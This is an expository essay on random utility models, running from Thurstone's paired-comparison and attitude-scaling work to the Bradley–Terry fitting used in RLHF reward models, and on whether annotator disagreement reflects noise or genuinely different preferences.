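# Random utility models from Thurstone to reward modelling, and whether disagreement is noise

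## What does a random utility model assume?

A random utility model is a mathematical description of choices that vary. It assumes that each option has a fixed value that nobody can observe, that a random disturbance is added to each value, and that a person chooses the option with the highest total. Psychologists have used such models since the 1920s, economists use them to predict what people will buy, and AI developers now use one to turn people's judgements of chatbot answers into scores for training.

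Developers train models on the judgments of annotators, who compare or rate the models' outputs. Suppose 100 annotators see the same question with two answers, A and B, and 70 say A is better. The other 30 may have misjudged, perhaps because they were tired or overlooked an error in B. Or they may have judged well but want something different from an answer.

A real example shows how hard it can be to tell the two readings apart. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) discuss a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the longer answer. Anyone who preferred the first would have had the fact wrong, since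 Zuma left office in 2018. But suppose both answers had named Ramaphosa and only one had included the warning. Someone who picked the bare name would then have made no mistake and would just prefer short answers. The dataset would record both cases the same way, as one chosen answer and one rejected answer.

### From hidden values to percentages

A judgement in which someone sees two options and picks one is a paired comparison. To explain many such judgements at once, the model gives each option a latent utility, written v: an unobserved number that accounts for how often people choose the option. The noise term, written e, is the random part, whatever one takes it to represent. The total for each answer is then

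U(A) = v(A) + e(A) and U(B) = v(B) + e(B).

The annotator picks A when U(A) is larger than U(B). Moving the terms around, that happens when e(B) − e(A) is smaller than v(A) − v(B). On the left stands a random quantity, on the right a fixed gap. If the noise does not itself depend on the utilities, the chance of preferring A is therefore a function of the gap and of nothing else:

P(A over B) = F(v(A) − v(B)).

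F rises from 0 to 1 as the gap grows. When both noise terms come independently from the same distribution, F(0) is one half, so two equally good answers split the annotators evenly. The shape of the curve depends on the assumed noise distribution. Normal noise gives Thurstone's law, and Gumbel noise gives the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model. If 70% of annotators choose A, the gap is about 0.85 on the logistic curve, or about 0.52 standard deviations of the noise difference on the normal curve.

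Neither number measures how much an answer benefits anyone. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so it doesn't change the probability of the data, as Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) point out in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*. Doubling every utility and every disturbance also leaves that probability unchanged. The scatter in people's judgements therefore sets the unit of the scale. If nearly everyone chooses one answer over another, it scores far higher, even if each of them thinks it only a little better.

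Statisticians estimate the utilities by maximum likelihood. They choose the utilities that make the annotators' answers most probable under the model, and this probability is called the likelihood. If annotators choose A 70 times and B 30 times, and p is the probability of choosing A, the likelihood is proportional to p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰, which is highest at p = 0.7.

The model fits the choices on a single pair perfectly, whatever the minority's reasons for disagreeing. It can be tested only when the same utilities have to explain choices across several pairs. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the logistic version implies that about 84% prefer A to C, but the observed share may be different.

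Developers cannot ask people about every answer a chatbot might give, so they train a reward model, which learns from annotators' comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its final output layer with a part that produces a single number. They then fit the whole model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, so that the score plays the role of v. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and because it relies on the fitted scores, the way the fitting step treated the 30 also affects the chatbot.

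### What "one utility plus noise" contains

The formula contains at least four assumptions, and a population can violate one of them while satisfying the rest.

A random utility model assumes, first, that every answer has a place on one scale. Accuracy, tone and length are combined into a single value, v(A), and only the differences between answers' values count. Preferences on such a scale cannot be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists circular preferences among the ways people depart from the model, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and yet C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. A might beat B on accuracy, B beat C on tone, and C beat A on brevity. One person can have such preferences, so they don't require disagreement between people. The scale also cannot represent an annotator who finds the two answers incomparable and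 would rather not choose.

The same values for everyone is a separate assumption, and an easy one to miss, because what expresses it is a missing label: v(A) does not mention who is judging. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, write out the ordinary model in just this form and observe that it leaves out systematic differences between users. Existing reward learning, they add, fits it anyway. The obvious repair is to give each annotator i a separate utility vᵢ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets up RLHF this way, with a latent utility and Gumbel noise for every annotator, and then averages the choice probabilities over all of them:

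pooled P(A over B) = the average over i of F(vᵢ(A) − vᵢ(B)).

An ordinary reward model fits a single v to that average. Many different collections of individual utilities produce the same average, so the fit does not distinguish among them.

Aouad and colleagues construct a population in which 70% slightly prefer an answer to the alternative and 30% strongly dislike it. If the slight preference has a utility of 1 and the strong dislike −10, both relative to the alternative, then with logistic noise the answer wins a little over 51% of comparisons. A single fitted utility therefore ranks the answer above the alternative, even though its average utility is 2.3 lower, assuming different people's utilities can be added at all.

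The model also assumes that the disturbances are independent of who is judging. Each judgement gets a fresh draw from the same distribution, so knowing that an annotator chose B last time doesn't help predict what that annotator will do next. Careless annotators break this assumption. The standard remedy, described by Liu and colleagues, is to multiply the gap by a reliability number β that differs for each annotator. With a gap of 0.85 in A's favour on the logistic curve, an annotator with β = 3 chooses A about 93% of the time, one with β = 0.5 about 60%, and one with β = 0 exactly 50%. No positive β brings the probability below 50%. Because such a model still assumes that all annotators share the same values, it can represent a person who consistently prefers B only as an unreliable judge of A's superiority.

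Finally, the simple version assumes that the noise has the same spread for every option. Random utility models don't require this, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues allow a wider spread for some options than for others. The difference in utility between two options then no longer determines by itself the percentage who choose each one, because the same difference produces a lopsided vote when both options have little noise and a closer vote when either has a lot.

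Disagreement about values contradicts the second assumption. Its effect on the other three depends on how the modeller handles it. If the modeller keeps a single v and treats differences between people as noise, the disturbances depend on who is judging, since an annotator who dislikes long answers will dissent on one comparison after another. The spreads also become unequal, because people react similarly to a bland answer, while a blunt joke delights some and offends others. A single scale may still hold for each person but fail for the group, because majority preferences can be cyclic even when no individual's are.

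None of this makes the model hard to fit. Azari Soufiani and colleagues interpret the random term purely as error: each option has a "ground truth" utility, each agent adds "subjective noise", and the group's choice becomes an estimate of a true state of the world. They fitted such models to votes from a public election and to people's rankings of sushi, and normal noise fitted both datasets better than Gumbel noise. The models could be fitted to the sushi data even though it is hard to see what a true ranking of sushi would be, or how someone who dislikes sea urchin could be wrong about it.

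### Wavering and disagreeing

A 70/30 split can have two sources. One person may answer the same comparison differently on different occasions (within-person variation), or different people may answer it differently (between-person disagreement). Within-person variation alone produces some between-person disagreement, because two people who share the same values will sometimes choose differently if each is a little inconsistent. Persistent disagreement is what would remain after averaging out each person's variation. Only this part shows that people want different things, or at least consistently judge by different standards.

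The same person's preferences can vary considerably from one occasion to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. This figure was 74% for answers they had first called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better. Ten people are a small sample, but each judged answers written for them alone, so differences between people cannot explain the reversals. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences, which is a reasonable way to treat wavering but would be a poor way to treat a minority with settled views.

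The 68% also allows a rough estimate of how many people favour each option. Someone who has a settled favourite and picks it 80% of the time will repeat an earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If we assume, unrealistically, that everyone wavers exactly this much on every pair, a first-round vote of 70 to 30 suggests that about 83 people favour A and 17 favour B. The table places that population between two extremes and gives the expected result of asking all 100 people the same question again.

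| Population | First round | Same choice second time | Of the 30 who chose B, choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 lean towards A and pick it 70% of the time | 70 to 30 | 58 | 9 |
| 83 favour A, 17 favour B, and each picks the favourite 80% of the time | 70 to 30 | 68 | 14 |
| 70 always pick A and 30 always pick B | 70 to 30 | 100 | 30 |

None of the disagreement in the top row is persistent, while all of it in the bottom row is. A developer who asks each person once and records no names sees the same vote in all three rows. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, in general, anonymous one-off choices between two options fit a uniformly noisy population and a persistently split one equally well.

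Even if we knew exactly which annotators waver, we would still not know what their wavering reflects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions usually behind the procedure: each person has a preference, the annotation task captures it, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Most critics have challenged the third assumption. The paper questions the first two, on the grounds that annotators' responses reflect stable preferences to varying degrees, depending on the task, the content and the person. An annotator with no settled view of two answers still has to choose one, and that choice is recorded in the same way as any other.

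Some of the inconsistency in a person's choices may not be random. Someone might always want short answers on a phone in the morning and long ones at a desk in the evening, but their choices will look random to a modeller who did not record the time of day. The noise term then reflects what the modeller did not record. It can also absorb differences between people when nobody records who made which judgement.

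## How did Thurstone carry a model of one observer over to a group?

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, came to measuring opinion from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities such as weight or brightness. In a typical experiment, an observer lifts two small cylinders and says which is heavier. Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931) that the subject was dull to teach, so he began asking students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. But the theory he used to turn their answers into measurements described one person judging the same pair hundreds of times, while his students mostly judged each pair once.

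### One observer on many occasions

An observer who repeatedly compares the same two cylinders does not always give the same answer. To explain this, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposes that each object sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, by which the observer tells it apart from other objects. He chose a name that leaves open whether the process is mental, neural or chemical, because his argument depends only on the process varying. For example, a sample of handwriting looks a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another. The process that the sample sets off most often determines its scale value, which corresponds to the latent utility v of a random utility model. The standard deviation of the processes around that value is the sample's discriminal dispersion, σ.

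The derivation, which Thurstone gives in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), follows a single judgement. Samples A and B each set off a process, and the observer calls A better if A's process happens to lie higher on the scale. Over many occasions the difference between the two processes forms a normal curve centred on v(A) − v(B). The share of occasions on which the observer chooses A is the part of this curve above zero. A table of the normal curve turns that share into x, the number of standard deviations by which the centre exceeds zero, which is 0.52 for a share of 70%. The distance between the samples is then x times the standard deviation of the difference:

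v(A) − v(B) = x √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r σ(A) σ(B)).

This is the law of comparative judgment. The r in the last term is the correlation between the two samples' departures from their usual values. An observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both samples, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because a fine sample can make the other look worse. Suppose an observer prefers A 70% of the time, and the dispersion is 1 for A and 2 for B. The distance between A and B is then 1.17 if r is zero, 0.91 if r is 0.5, and 1.39 if r is −0.5.

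Each sample has its own dispersion because some are harder to place than others. Thurstone mentions handwriting in German script, which might provoke prejudiced judgements. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) shows that when dispersions vary, two differences can be noticed equally often without being equal in size. Suppose B lies 1 unit above A and C lies 1.5 units above B, and the dispersions are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C. Judges will prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B just as often, although the second difference is larger.

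### Five cases

The full law has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair of samples could have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore sets out five cases, each adding an assumption to those before it.

| Case | What it adds | Distance v(A) − v(B) |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges each pair many times, and r is practically the same for every pair | x √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r σ(A) σ(B)) |
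| II | A group replaces the observer, each member judges each pair once, and the values they perceive in a sample form a normal curve | The same |
| III | r is zero | x √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) |
| IV | The dispersions differ only moderately | 0.707 x (σ(A) + σ(B)) |
| V | The dispersions are all equal | 1.414 x σ |

Five samples make ten pairs, and so ten equations. One sample's scale value is set as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves nine unknowns to find, made up of four scale values, four dispersions and r. Five is therefore the smallest number of samples for which Case I has a solution. Setting r to zero lowers the minimum to four, and Thurstone thought this fairly safe for things as complex as handwriting, where contrast is slight. Case IV replaces the square root with a sum, which made the equations much easier to solve by hand and loses little accuracy. With dispersions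 of 1 and 1.5, the result is about 2% too small.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse work, and only after an experimental test had shown that the dispersions were equal. Yet Case V is the version that statisticians call the Thurstone model. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes it as F(v(A) − v(B)), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula omits the separate dispersions, though some later models include them again.

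Cases III to V simplify the arithmetic. Case II changes whose variation the law describes.

### A definition for one person, an assumption for many

Thurstone says the normal curve is not an assumption for a single observer. The psychological scale is an artificial construct that can be spaced in any convenient way, and the psychologist spaces it so that the processes set off by a given sample form a normal curve. If the curve were lopsided, one could stretch one side of the scale until it was symmetrical.

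Such a stretch always exists for one sample, but a single spacing may not make every curve in a whole series normal at once, so the definition implies a claim that an experiment can refute. The test in *Psychophysical Analysis* uses a third sample, K. From how often the observer prefers K to A and K to B, one can calculate the distance between A and B. If normal curves fit the series, the calculated distance is the same whichever sample is used as K. Thurstone reports that most of his experiments came reasonably close to this and that the normal curve failed for certain stimuli.

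Thurstone's scale is spaced so that one person's varying perceptions form a normal curve, but whether several hundred people's perceptions also form one on that scale is an empirical question. Thurstone considers the assumption that they do probably safe for the apparent weight of a cylinder and less certain for handwriting or English composition. He accepts it for practical purposes, as long as the judges are not "split in some curious way" because some like and others dislike a particular feature of the sample. A class in which half the judges disliked German script would fail this condition.

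In practice nobody had fixed the scale beforehand. If each person gives one answer per pair, the data don't show how much any one person's judgments vary, so the scale's spacing and unit must both come from the spread across the group. This changes the meaning of the dispersion, which *A Law of Comparative Judgment* introduces as the variation in how the same observer perceives one stimulus on different occasions. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, from the same year, a large dispersion means that several hundred judges differ considerably in how much excellence they see in a stimulus.

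Suppose judge i perceives A at v(A) + tᵢ(A) + eᵢ(A), where v(A) is the group average, tᵢ(A) is the judge's lasting departure from it, and eᵢ(A) is momentary fluctuation. If t and e are independent, the square of the group's dispersion is the sum of their variances. The law of comparative judgment uses only this total, so, like a single 70/30 vote, it cannot separate lasting differences between judges from momentary fluctuation.

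Some lasting differences between people cancel out when they compare objects. Andrich's *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978) adds to the model a term for each person's general mood. A judge who marks everything down by the same amount marks down both members of a pair, so the amount cancels. But a judge's particular taste for one object does not cancel, and it affects every comparison that judge makes with that object. Cattelan therefore allows that comparisons by the same judge may depend on one another.

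Some recent work based on Thurstone's model does not allow for differences in taste. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) describes the model as one in which everyone takes noisy measurements of the same true values, with less noise for more reliable people. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies a version of it to couriers who judge the difficulty of delivery routes, and attributes their disagreements to differences in expertise, not preference. In both papers the noise level depends on the judge, whereas in Thurstone's model it depended on the thing judged. Assuming that true values exist is reasonable for couriers, since some routes really are harder to deliver, but it is harder to justify for the questions Thurstone turned to next.

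### How serious is an offence?

For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, ranging from vagrancy to homicide. They had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if necessary. He also gave them a sheet of definitions, because some students in earlier trials had not known the terms. Thurstone was measuring how serious the students thought the offences were. He acknowledged that their ranking might be quite wrong by some objective standard, but set that question aside.

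Thurstone explains the principle with three imaginary offences. Suppose 90% of judges say that A is worse than B, and 55% say that B is worse than C. A and B must then be much further apart on the scale than B and C. The normal table gives separations of 1.28 and 0.13 standard deviations of the difference. Adding them puts A 1.41 above C, so about 92% of judges should say that A is worse than C.

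To justify the calculation, Thurstone first imagines one student who fills in the list several hundred times and judges a given offence a little more harshly on some occasions than on others. He then admits that he has only one set of answers from each of 266 students, and calls this "a weak point in the argument". He has to assume that each offence has some average seriousness for the whole group, and that judgements far from the average are rarer than judgements near it.

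Thurstone gives two reasons for finding this plausible. If extreme judgements had been as common as moderate ones, plotting one column of his table of percentages against another would have given a straight line, but the plot was not straight. He found it more convincing that the finished scale could reproduce the percentages he had started from. For example, seduction had a scale value of 2.27 and a dispersion of 0.44, and forgery had 1.56 and 0.61. The distance between them is 0.71 and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.75, so x is 0.94. The scale therefore predicts that 83% of students would call seduction the worse offence, and 82% did. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9.

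A fit this good does not rule out a split group. Suppose half the students thought bootlegging grave and half thought it trivial, placing it at 2 and −2 on the scale, and everyone's judgement of every offence varied with a dispersion of 1. Then 39% would judge bootlegging worse than an offence that they all placed at 1. If the two camps were described by a single normal curve with the same mean and overall spread, the law would predict 34%. For an offence that everyone placed at 2, the true figure would be 25% and the prediction 21%. Errors of this size would not have stood out in Thurstone's results.

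Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, found that real answers can hide such divisions. He had 80 students compare 10 offences in pairs. Thurstone's method fitted the pooled answers excellently and gave a scale much like the original. But Borg's analysis of individual students showed that 69% of the averaged data combined answers from distinct subgroups, whose members sorted the offences into sets that were incomparable in seriousness. Many of the students had no single scale of seriousness that included all ten offences. Borg concluded that the scale from the pooled answers describes a regularity of the population.

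Dropping the normal curve would not have solved this problem. Guttman (1946), in *An Approach for Quantifying Paired Comparisons and Rank Order*, developed a method without hypothetical distributions while working on the US Army's points system for demobilisation. The method assigns the numbers that best separate the things each individual judged higher from those they judged lower, but it still gives each thing one number for the whole group.

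Thurstone's scale reversed the majority's order for one pair of offences. In the direct comparison, 56% of the students judged homicide worse than rape, but the scale, which draws on each offence's comparisons with all the others, ranked rape as worse. Thurstone suggested that unreliable data might fully explain the reversal, which is possible because 56% of 266 answers is only about two standard errors from an even split. The reversal could also occur if homicide divided the students more than rape did. A minority who took a lenient view of homicide would lower its average position even if most students still placed it at the top.

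*Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (Stone, 2000) repeated the study with the same materials and 260 students, and homicide came out as the most serious crime. The new scale values correlated at 0.51 with those of 1927, and seduction and bootlegging had both become less serious. Stone found the similarity remarkable, although this correlation means that each set of values accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other. A student in 1999 who thought bootlegging a minor matter disagreed with the opinions of 1927 rather than making an error in observing them.

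### Which people would you rather associate with?

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone collected openly personal judgements by asking 239 undergraduates which of two groups they would rather associate with. His list of 21 groups, which mixed nationalities with races and religions in the categories of the time, gave 210 pairs. He wanted a severe test, so he kept the class as mixed as he found it. The students were 64% Protestant, 15% Jewish and 10% Catholic, and at least 40% of their parents and grandparents had been born abroad. He applied Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, to this class. The predicted percentages differed from the observed ones by an average of 3 percentage points.

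The fit was worst for "Jew", with an average error of 6 points. Thurstone pointed out that some of the students were Jewish and that prejudice against Jews was common among the rest. Attitudes might therefore have had two peaks, or at least an unusually wide spread. He had warned about this kind of split the year before, and Case V made it easier to notice because it assumes the same dispersion for every entry. In the example above, giving bootlegging the same dispersion of 1 as the other offences would make the law predict 24%, when the true figure was 39%.

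Thurstone also printed 21 of the pairs twice, scattered through the form. The two percentages for a repeated pair differed by 1.9 points on average, and he used this figure to judge how much of the 3-point misfit came from unreliable percentages. He could also have used the repeats to count how many students changed their answers, but he reported only the totals, which stay the same when equal numbers switch in each direction. If every student had chosen afresh each time with a 70% chance of picking the more popular group, the two percentages would have differed by about 3.3 points on average. The smaller observed difference may mean that students tended to stick to their answers, but pairs on which nearly everyone agreed would also produce small differences.

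Thurstone calls the dispersions in this study "discriminal errors". In an experiment with lifted weights, someone who says that a 95-gram cylinder is heavier than a 100-gram one is wrong. A question about liking has no correct answer apart from what the student likes. Students could still depart from their own usual preferences by underlining the wrong name, guessing between two groups they liked equally, or feeling differently that day. But a student who preferred Italians to Englishmen when most of the class preferred Englishmen differed from the class average without being mistaken about either group.

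Thurstone said in his 1931 address that these scale values describe the students as much as the nationalities, and that Italian or Russian students would undoubtedly have produced radically different values. He also reported an experiment with 1,500 forms, each asking one of five questions, such as which nationality the student would rather have as a neighbour or have a sister marry. The nationalities came out in the same order for all five questions. That is good evidence that the scale measured a general like or dislike, but only that of the class as a whole.

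Thurstone also wanted to use the scale to compare how tolerant different groups were. Someone with no strong preferences among nationalities would choose more or less at random, so in a tolerant group the percentages would stay near 50 and the scale values close together. He therefore proposed the spread of the scale values as a measure of intolerance. But if a class were split evenly into two camps, each of which liked the nationalities the other disliked, its percentages would also be close to 50, and it would count as very tolerant by this measure.

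### Thurstone's later view

By the 1950s Thurstone was explicitly using dispersion to describe differences in what people want. In a 1952 lecture, published as *The Measurement of Value*, he imagines two election candidates who are equally popular on average. One has a wide dispersion, with some voters very enthusiastic about him and others hating him, while few feel strongly about his rival. The two split the vote evenly. If a third candidate enters who is as popular on average and as uncontroversial as the rival, the divisive candidate keeps the half of the voters who like him, and the other two get about a quarter each. The dispersion decides who wins even though no voter has misjudged anything.

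Thurstone also gave up the group assumption for some types of stimuli. In his introduction to a group of papers in a later collection, also called *The Measurement of Value*, he writes that a normal curve across people is defensible for many types of stimuli but "almost certainly not valid" for others, such as artichokes, oysters and corn bread. He describes a new method that assumes only that one person's repeated judgements vary normally. Whether a population's tastes are normal, skewed or two-peaked then becomes an empirical question, and the law of comparative judgment applies to the record of how consistently each person judges.

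## How did attitude scaling treat judges who disagreed?

Thurstone's scales of crimes and nationalities gave each item one value for a whole class of students, so they could not show where any one student stood. *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928) proposed a method that could. Judges first decide how far each statement on a list leans towards one side of an issue, and a second group, the respondents, then say which statements they agree with. Thurstone treats variation among the judges as a fault in the statements, and variation among the respondents as what he wants to measure.

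### Sorting and endorsing

To build a scale of attitudes from pacifism to militarism, for example, a researcher collects 100 to 150 short statements of opinion, edits them down to 80 or 100, and prints each on a card. Two or three hundred judges sort the cards into eleven piles, from the most pacifist to the most militarist, without giving their own opinions. Sorting takes much less work than comparing the statements in pairs and calculating the distances between them with the law of comparative judgment, because 100 statements make 4,950 pairs.

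A statement's scale value is the point on the line below which half the judges place it. Its ambiguity is the spread of their placements, and Thurstone drops statements with a large spread. He picks twenty or thirty evenly spaced statements from the rest. Respondents mark every statement they agree with, and each person's score is the average scale value of the marked statements.

The scores show how opinion is distributed in a group. In the crime study, Thurstone had assumed that a group's perceptions form a normal curve. Here he sees "no reason whatever to assume" that people's opinions on any subject do, so a group with two opposed camps produces a curve with two peaks.

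The different treatment is justified because judges and respondents answer different questions. A pacifist and a militarist can agree that a sentence condemning all wars is pacifist, though only one of them would endorse it. If judges disagree about where a sentence belongs, the natural conclusion is that the sentence is unclear. Thurstone, in *Commentary on Rice's "Statistical Studies of Social Attitudes and Public Opinion"*, gives the example "Many churches are now being built", which judges would find hard to place because it only reports a fact. He also discusses a statement that expressed impatience with Black Americans' dependence on white sympathy and demanded that they be made to work. Some judges would read it as favourable to Black people and others as hostile, so it too would be dropped. But each of those judges might have a definite reading, which might depend on their own views.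 The measure of ambiguity is the same whether judges are unsure or firmly disagree with each other.

Thurstone did not treat all variation among respondents as data. Judges agreed on where to place the statement "I don't believe church-going will do anyone any harm", but both devout people and opponents of the church endorsed it. He removed it as irrelevant because people's answers did not follow their position on the scale.

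A measure of a group's disagreement can mix differences between people with the range of views each person is willing to accept, which Thurstone elsewhere calls tolerance. In 1928 he preferred to take the standard deviation of the scale values of all the statements that a group endorses. Suppose everyone in one group endorses two statements, at 3 and 7, while in another group half the people endorse only the first and half only the second. The standard deviation is 2 in both groups, even though the people in the first group agree completely. In his 1931 address Thurstone instead used the standard deviation of people's individual scores, which is zero in the first group and 2 in the second.

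### Hinckley's test

The method needs judges who would place the statements the same way whatever their own opinions. Thurstone compared this to a yardstick, whose length should not depend on whether it measures a rug or a picture. If 85% of militarists call one statement more militarist than another, about 85% of pacifists should too. He assumed this was true until someone could test it.

Hinckley, in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932), ran the test on attitudes to the social position of Black Americans. He collected 230 statements, ranging from extreme subordination to full equality. Over a year he cut them to 114, with Thurstone and three others marking any they thought ambiguous or irrelevant. He then recruited 850 students from nine schools, 600 white and 250 Black, to sort the statements into eleven piles.

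Before sorting, each student marked the one of six short statements closest to their own view. White students who chose an unfavourable statement formed the first group, and those who chose a favourable one formed the second. Hinckley set aside white students who were neutral or contradicted themselves. The Black students formed the third group, whatever they had marked.

The scale values from the two white groups correlated at 0.98, and those from the prejudiced white group and the Black students correlated at 0.935. Hinckley used the first group's values to pick 32 statements for a finished scale, and the second group put them in the same order with one exception. He concluded that the sorters' own positions do not affect a carefully made scale. Thurstone told his audience in 1931 that the three scales were practically identical.

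But a correlation is a weak test of whether two scales are identical. It stays the same if one group places every statement a pile higher than the other does, or spaces them all twice as widely. Hinckley found that the prejudiced white students placed statements about a quarter of a pile nearer the favourable end than the other white group did, a shift he thought could be due to chance.

The correlation between two groups' scale values can stay high even when they differ widely in the middle of the scale. Suppose one group spaces the statements evenly from 0 to 11. A second group agrees about the two ends but places everything in between closer to the hostile end, so that each of its values is the first group's value squared and then divided by 11. A neutral statement then drops from 5.5 to 2.75, a shift of a quarter of the whole scale, yet the correlation is 0.97. Hinckley checked for curvature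 and found little, so the sorters he kept probably did not differ this much, but the check did not cover the sorters he removed.

Hinckley noticed that some students bunched many statements into a few piles, and he dropped everyone who put 30 or more of the 114 in any one pile. He believed the statements were spread fairly evenly over the scale, which would put about ten in each pile, so he took a pile of 30 as a sign of carelessness and poor discrimination. He wrote that some white students bunched statements at the extremes, but that this was "especially noticeable in the Negro subjects". He does not report how many people the rule removed, or from which groups.

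The rule assumes part of what the study was meant to test, because people with different attitudes might have disagreed about whether the statements were evenly spread. A Black student who found most of the statements that fell short of full equality about equally hostile would have put far more than 30 of them in one pile, and Hinckley would have discarded that student as careless. His correlations therefore show only that the scales agreed among people who spread the statements out roughly as he expected. This limitation also matters when AI developers filter out annotators whose answers look unreliable.

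Refusals may have removed more disagreement. At one Black college, students resented the study so much that about half the class declined to take part. The other half sorted much as everyone else did, which Hinckley took as evidence that strong feeling does not affect sorting. But the students who refused may have been those who would have sorted most differently.

Hinckley acknowledged that sorters might differ in their standards. Eating with a Black person might seem the highest form of social recognition to one sorter and ordinary to another who lives where it is customary. Two groups with different standards could produce quite different scales. He considered this separate from the sorters' attitudes and left it for later research. Standards and attitudes would be hard to separate in practice, since what people are used to probably affects both.

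### What the bunching meant

The psychologists Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif returned to Hinckley's 114 statements in two papers, published in 1952 and 1953. Sherif describes the research as a whole in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*. He and Hovland expected people with a strong stand to judge other positions by their distance from their own. These people would be selective about what they accepted and would place neutral statements towards the opposite end of the scale.

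About 300 college students, a third of them Black, sorted the statements twice, roughly two weeks apart. In one session they had to use eleven piles, and in the other they could use as many as they liked. The order of the tasks varied between students, who were not told at the first session that there would be a second. Students with strong views crowded statements into the extreme piles, especially the one furthest from their own position. Those with moderate views spread the statements more evenly.

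The students who bunched statements when given eleven piles were the ones who used only three or four in the second session, when they were free to choose the number, and their bunching then became even more pronounced. Their largest pile lay opposite their own view, which laziness would not explain, although it might explain why they used few piles both times. This is good evidence that much of the bunching was persistent disagreement about how the statements should be grouped.

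People can agree completely about the order of items and still disagree about how to group them. Sherif cites an experiment by Carolyn Sherif in which students sorted 100 cards numbered from 1 to 100. When the cards showed only numbers, the students grouped them by convenient divisions of the decimal system. When each number had a dollar sign and stood for the price of a garment, the groupings reflected the students' incomes and social standing, so students who agreed that $60 was more than $40 could still disagree about which prices were reasonable.

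Sherif objected to paired comparisons as a starting point for measuring attitudes. Someone who suffers racial discrimination may be able to say whether it is worse in housing or at work, but the answer doesn't show that they find both unacceptable. He thought researchers should first find out where each person draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable positions, and only then ask how they rank the positions within each category.

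Critics offered other explanations for the bunching. One was that Black students used fewer piles because they had received a poorer education. The psychologist Harry Upshaw argued in 1962 that the shifts appeared because some sorters' own views lay outside the range of Hinckley's statements. LaFave and Sherif, in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* (1968), tried to answer both. They asked 317 students to sort 25 descriptions of people by how integrationist or segregationist each was, using any number of piles. The descriptions covered both extremes. The students then labelled the piles they found acceptable or objectionable, and could leave others unlabelled.

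| Group | Students | Used five or more piles | Accepted fewer descriptions than they rejected | Left at least one pile unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 95 | 7% | over 87% | 29.5% |
| White members of a southern fraternity | 78 | 23% | 59% | 30.7% |
| Other white students | 144 | 36% | under half | 41.7% |

The fraternity was known for its attachment to southern traditions, and its members also used fewer piles than the other white students. That makes poorer education a less convincing explanation. LaFave and Sherif's reply to Upshaw is weaker. They found that moderate descriptions usually had a wider spread of placements than extreme ones, and took this as further evidence that attitudes shift the middle of the scale. However, they calculated the spread over all the students together, so the same result would appear if everyone found moderate descriptions harder to place,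 whatever their own attitudes.

A 1955 review by Webb, which LaFave and Sherif cite, had already concluded that judges' strong attitudes affect their sorting under certain conditions. Hinckley's high correlations are compatible with that, because judges with opposed views can put the statements in much the same order, and moderate judges may space them similarly too. The distances between statements are less reliable when strongly committed people do the sorting, particularly for statements near the middle.

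### Preferences that depend on where a person stands

Methods that place objects on a scale usually treat people as random replicates of one another, whose differences are only noise (Revelle, 2025, *An introduction to Psychometric Theory*). The psychologist Clyde Coombs developed an alternative for preferences, called unfolding. It places the options and each person's ideal point on the same line, and a person prefers whichever of two options is nearer their ideal point.

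Revelle asks his students how many children they would like to have. As a simple example, suppose three people rank having no children, two children and five children, and assume for now that the distances between the options match the differences in the number of children.

| Person | Ideal number | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
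| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

All three agree that two children lies between none and five. If they compared the options in pairs by size, as Thurstone's judges compare statements by how militarist they are, they would give identical answers. When they compare the options by preference, they split two to one on every pair. The majority prefers two children to none, none to five, and two to five. A single ranking for the group would therefore put two children first, none second and five last.

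Three of their nine choices contradict that ranking. Ana prefers none to two, and Cleo prefers five to both none and two. A model with one utility for everyone would treat these three choices as noise, but their three separate ideal points account for all nine exactly.

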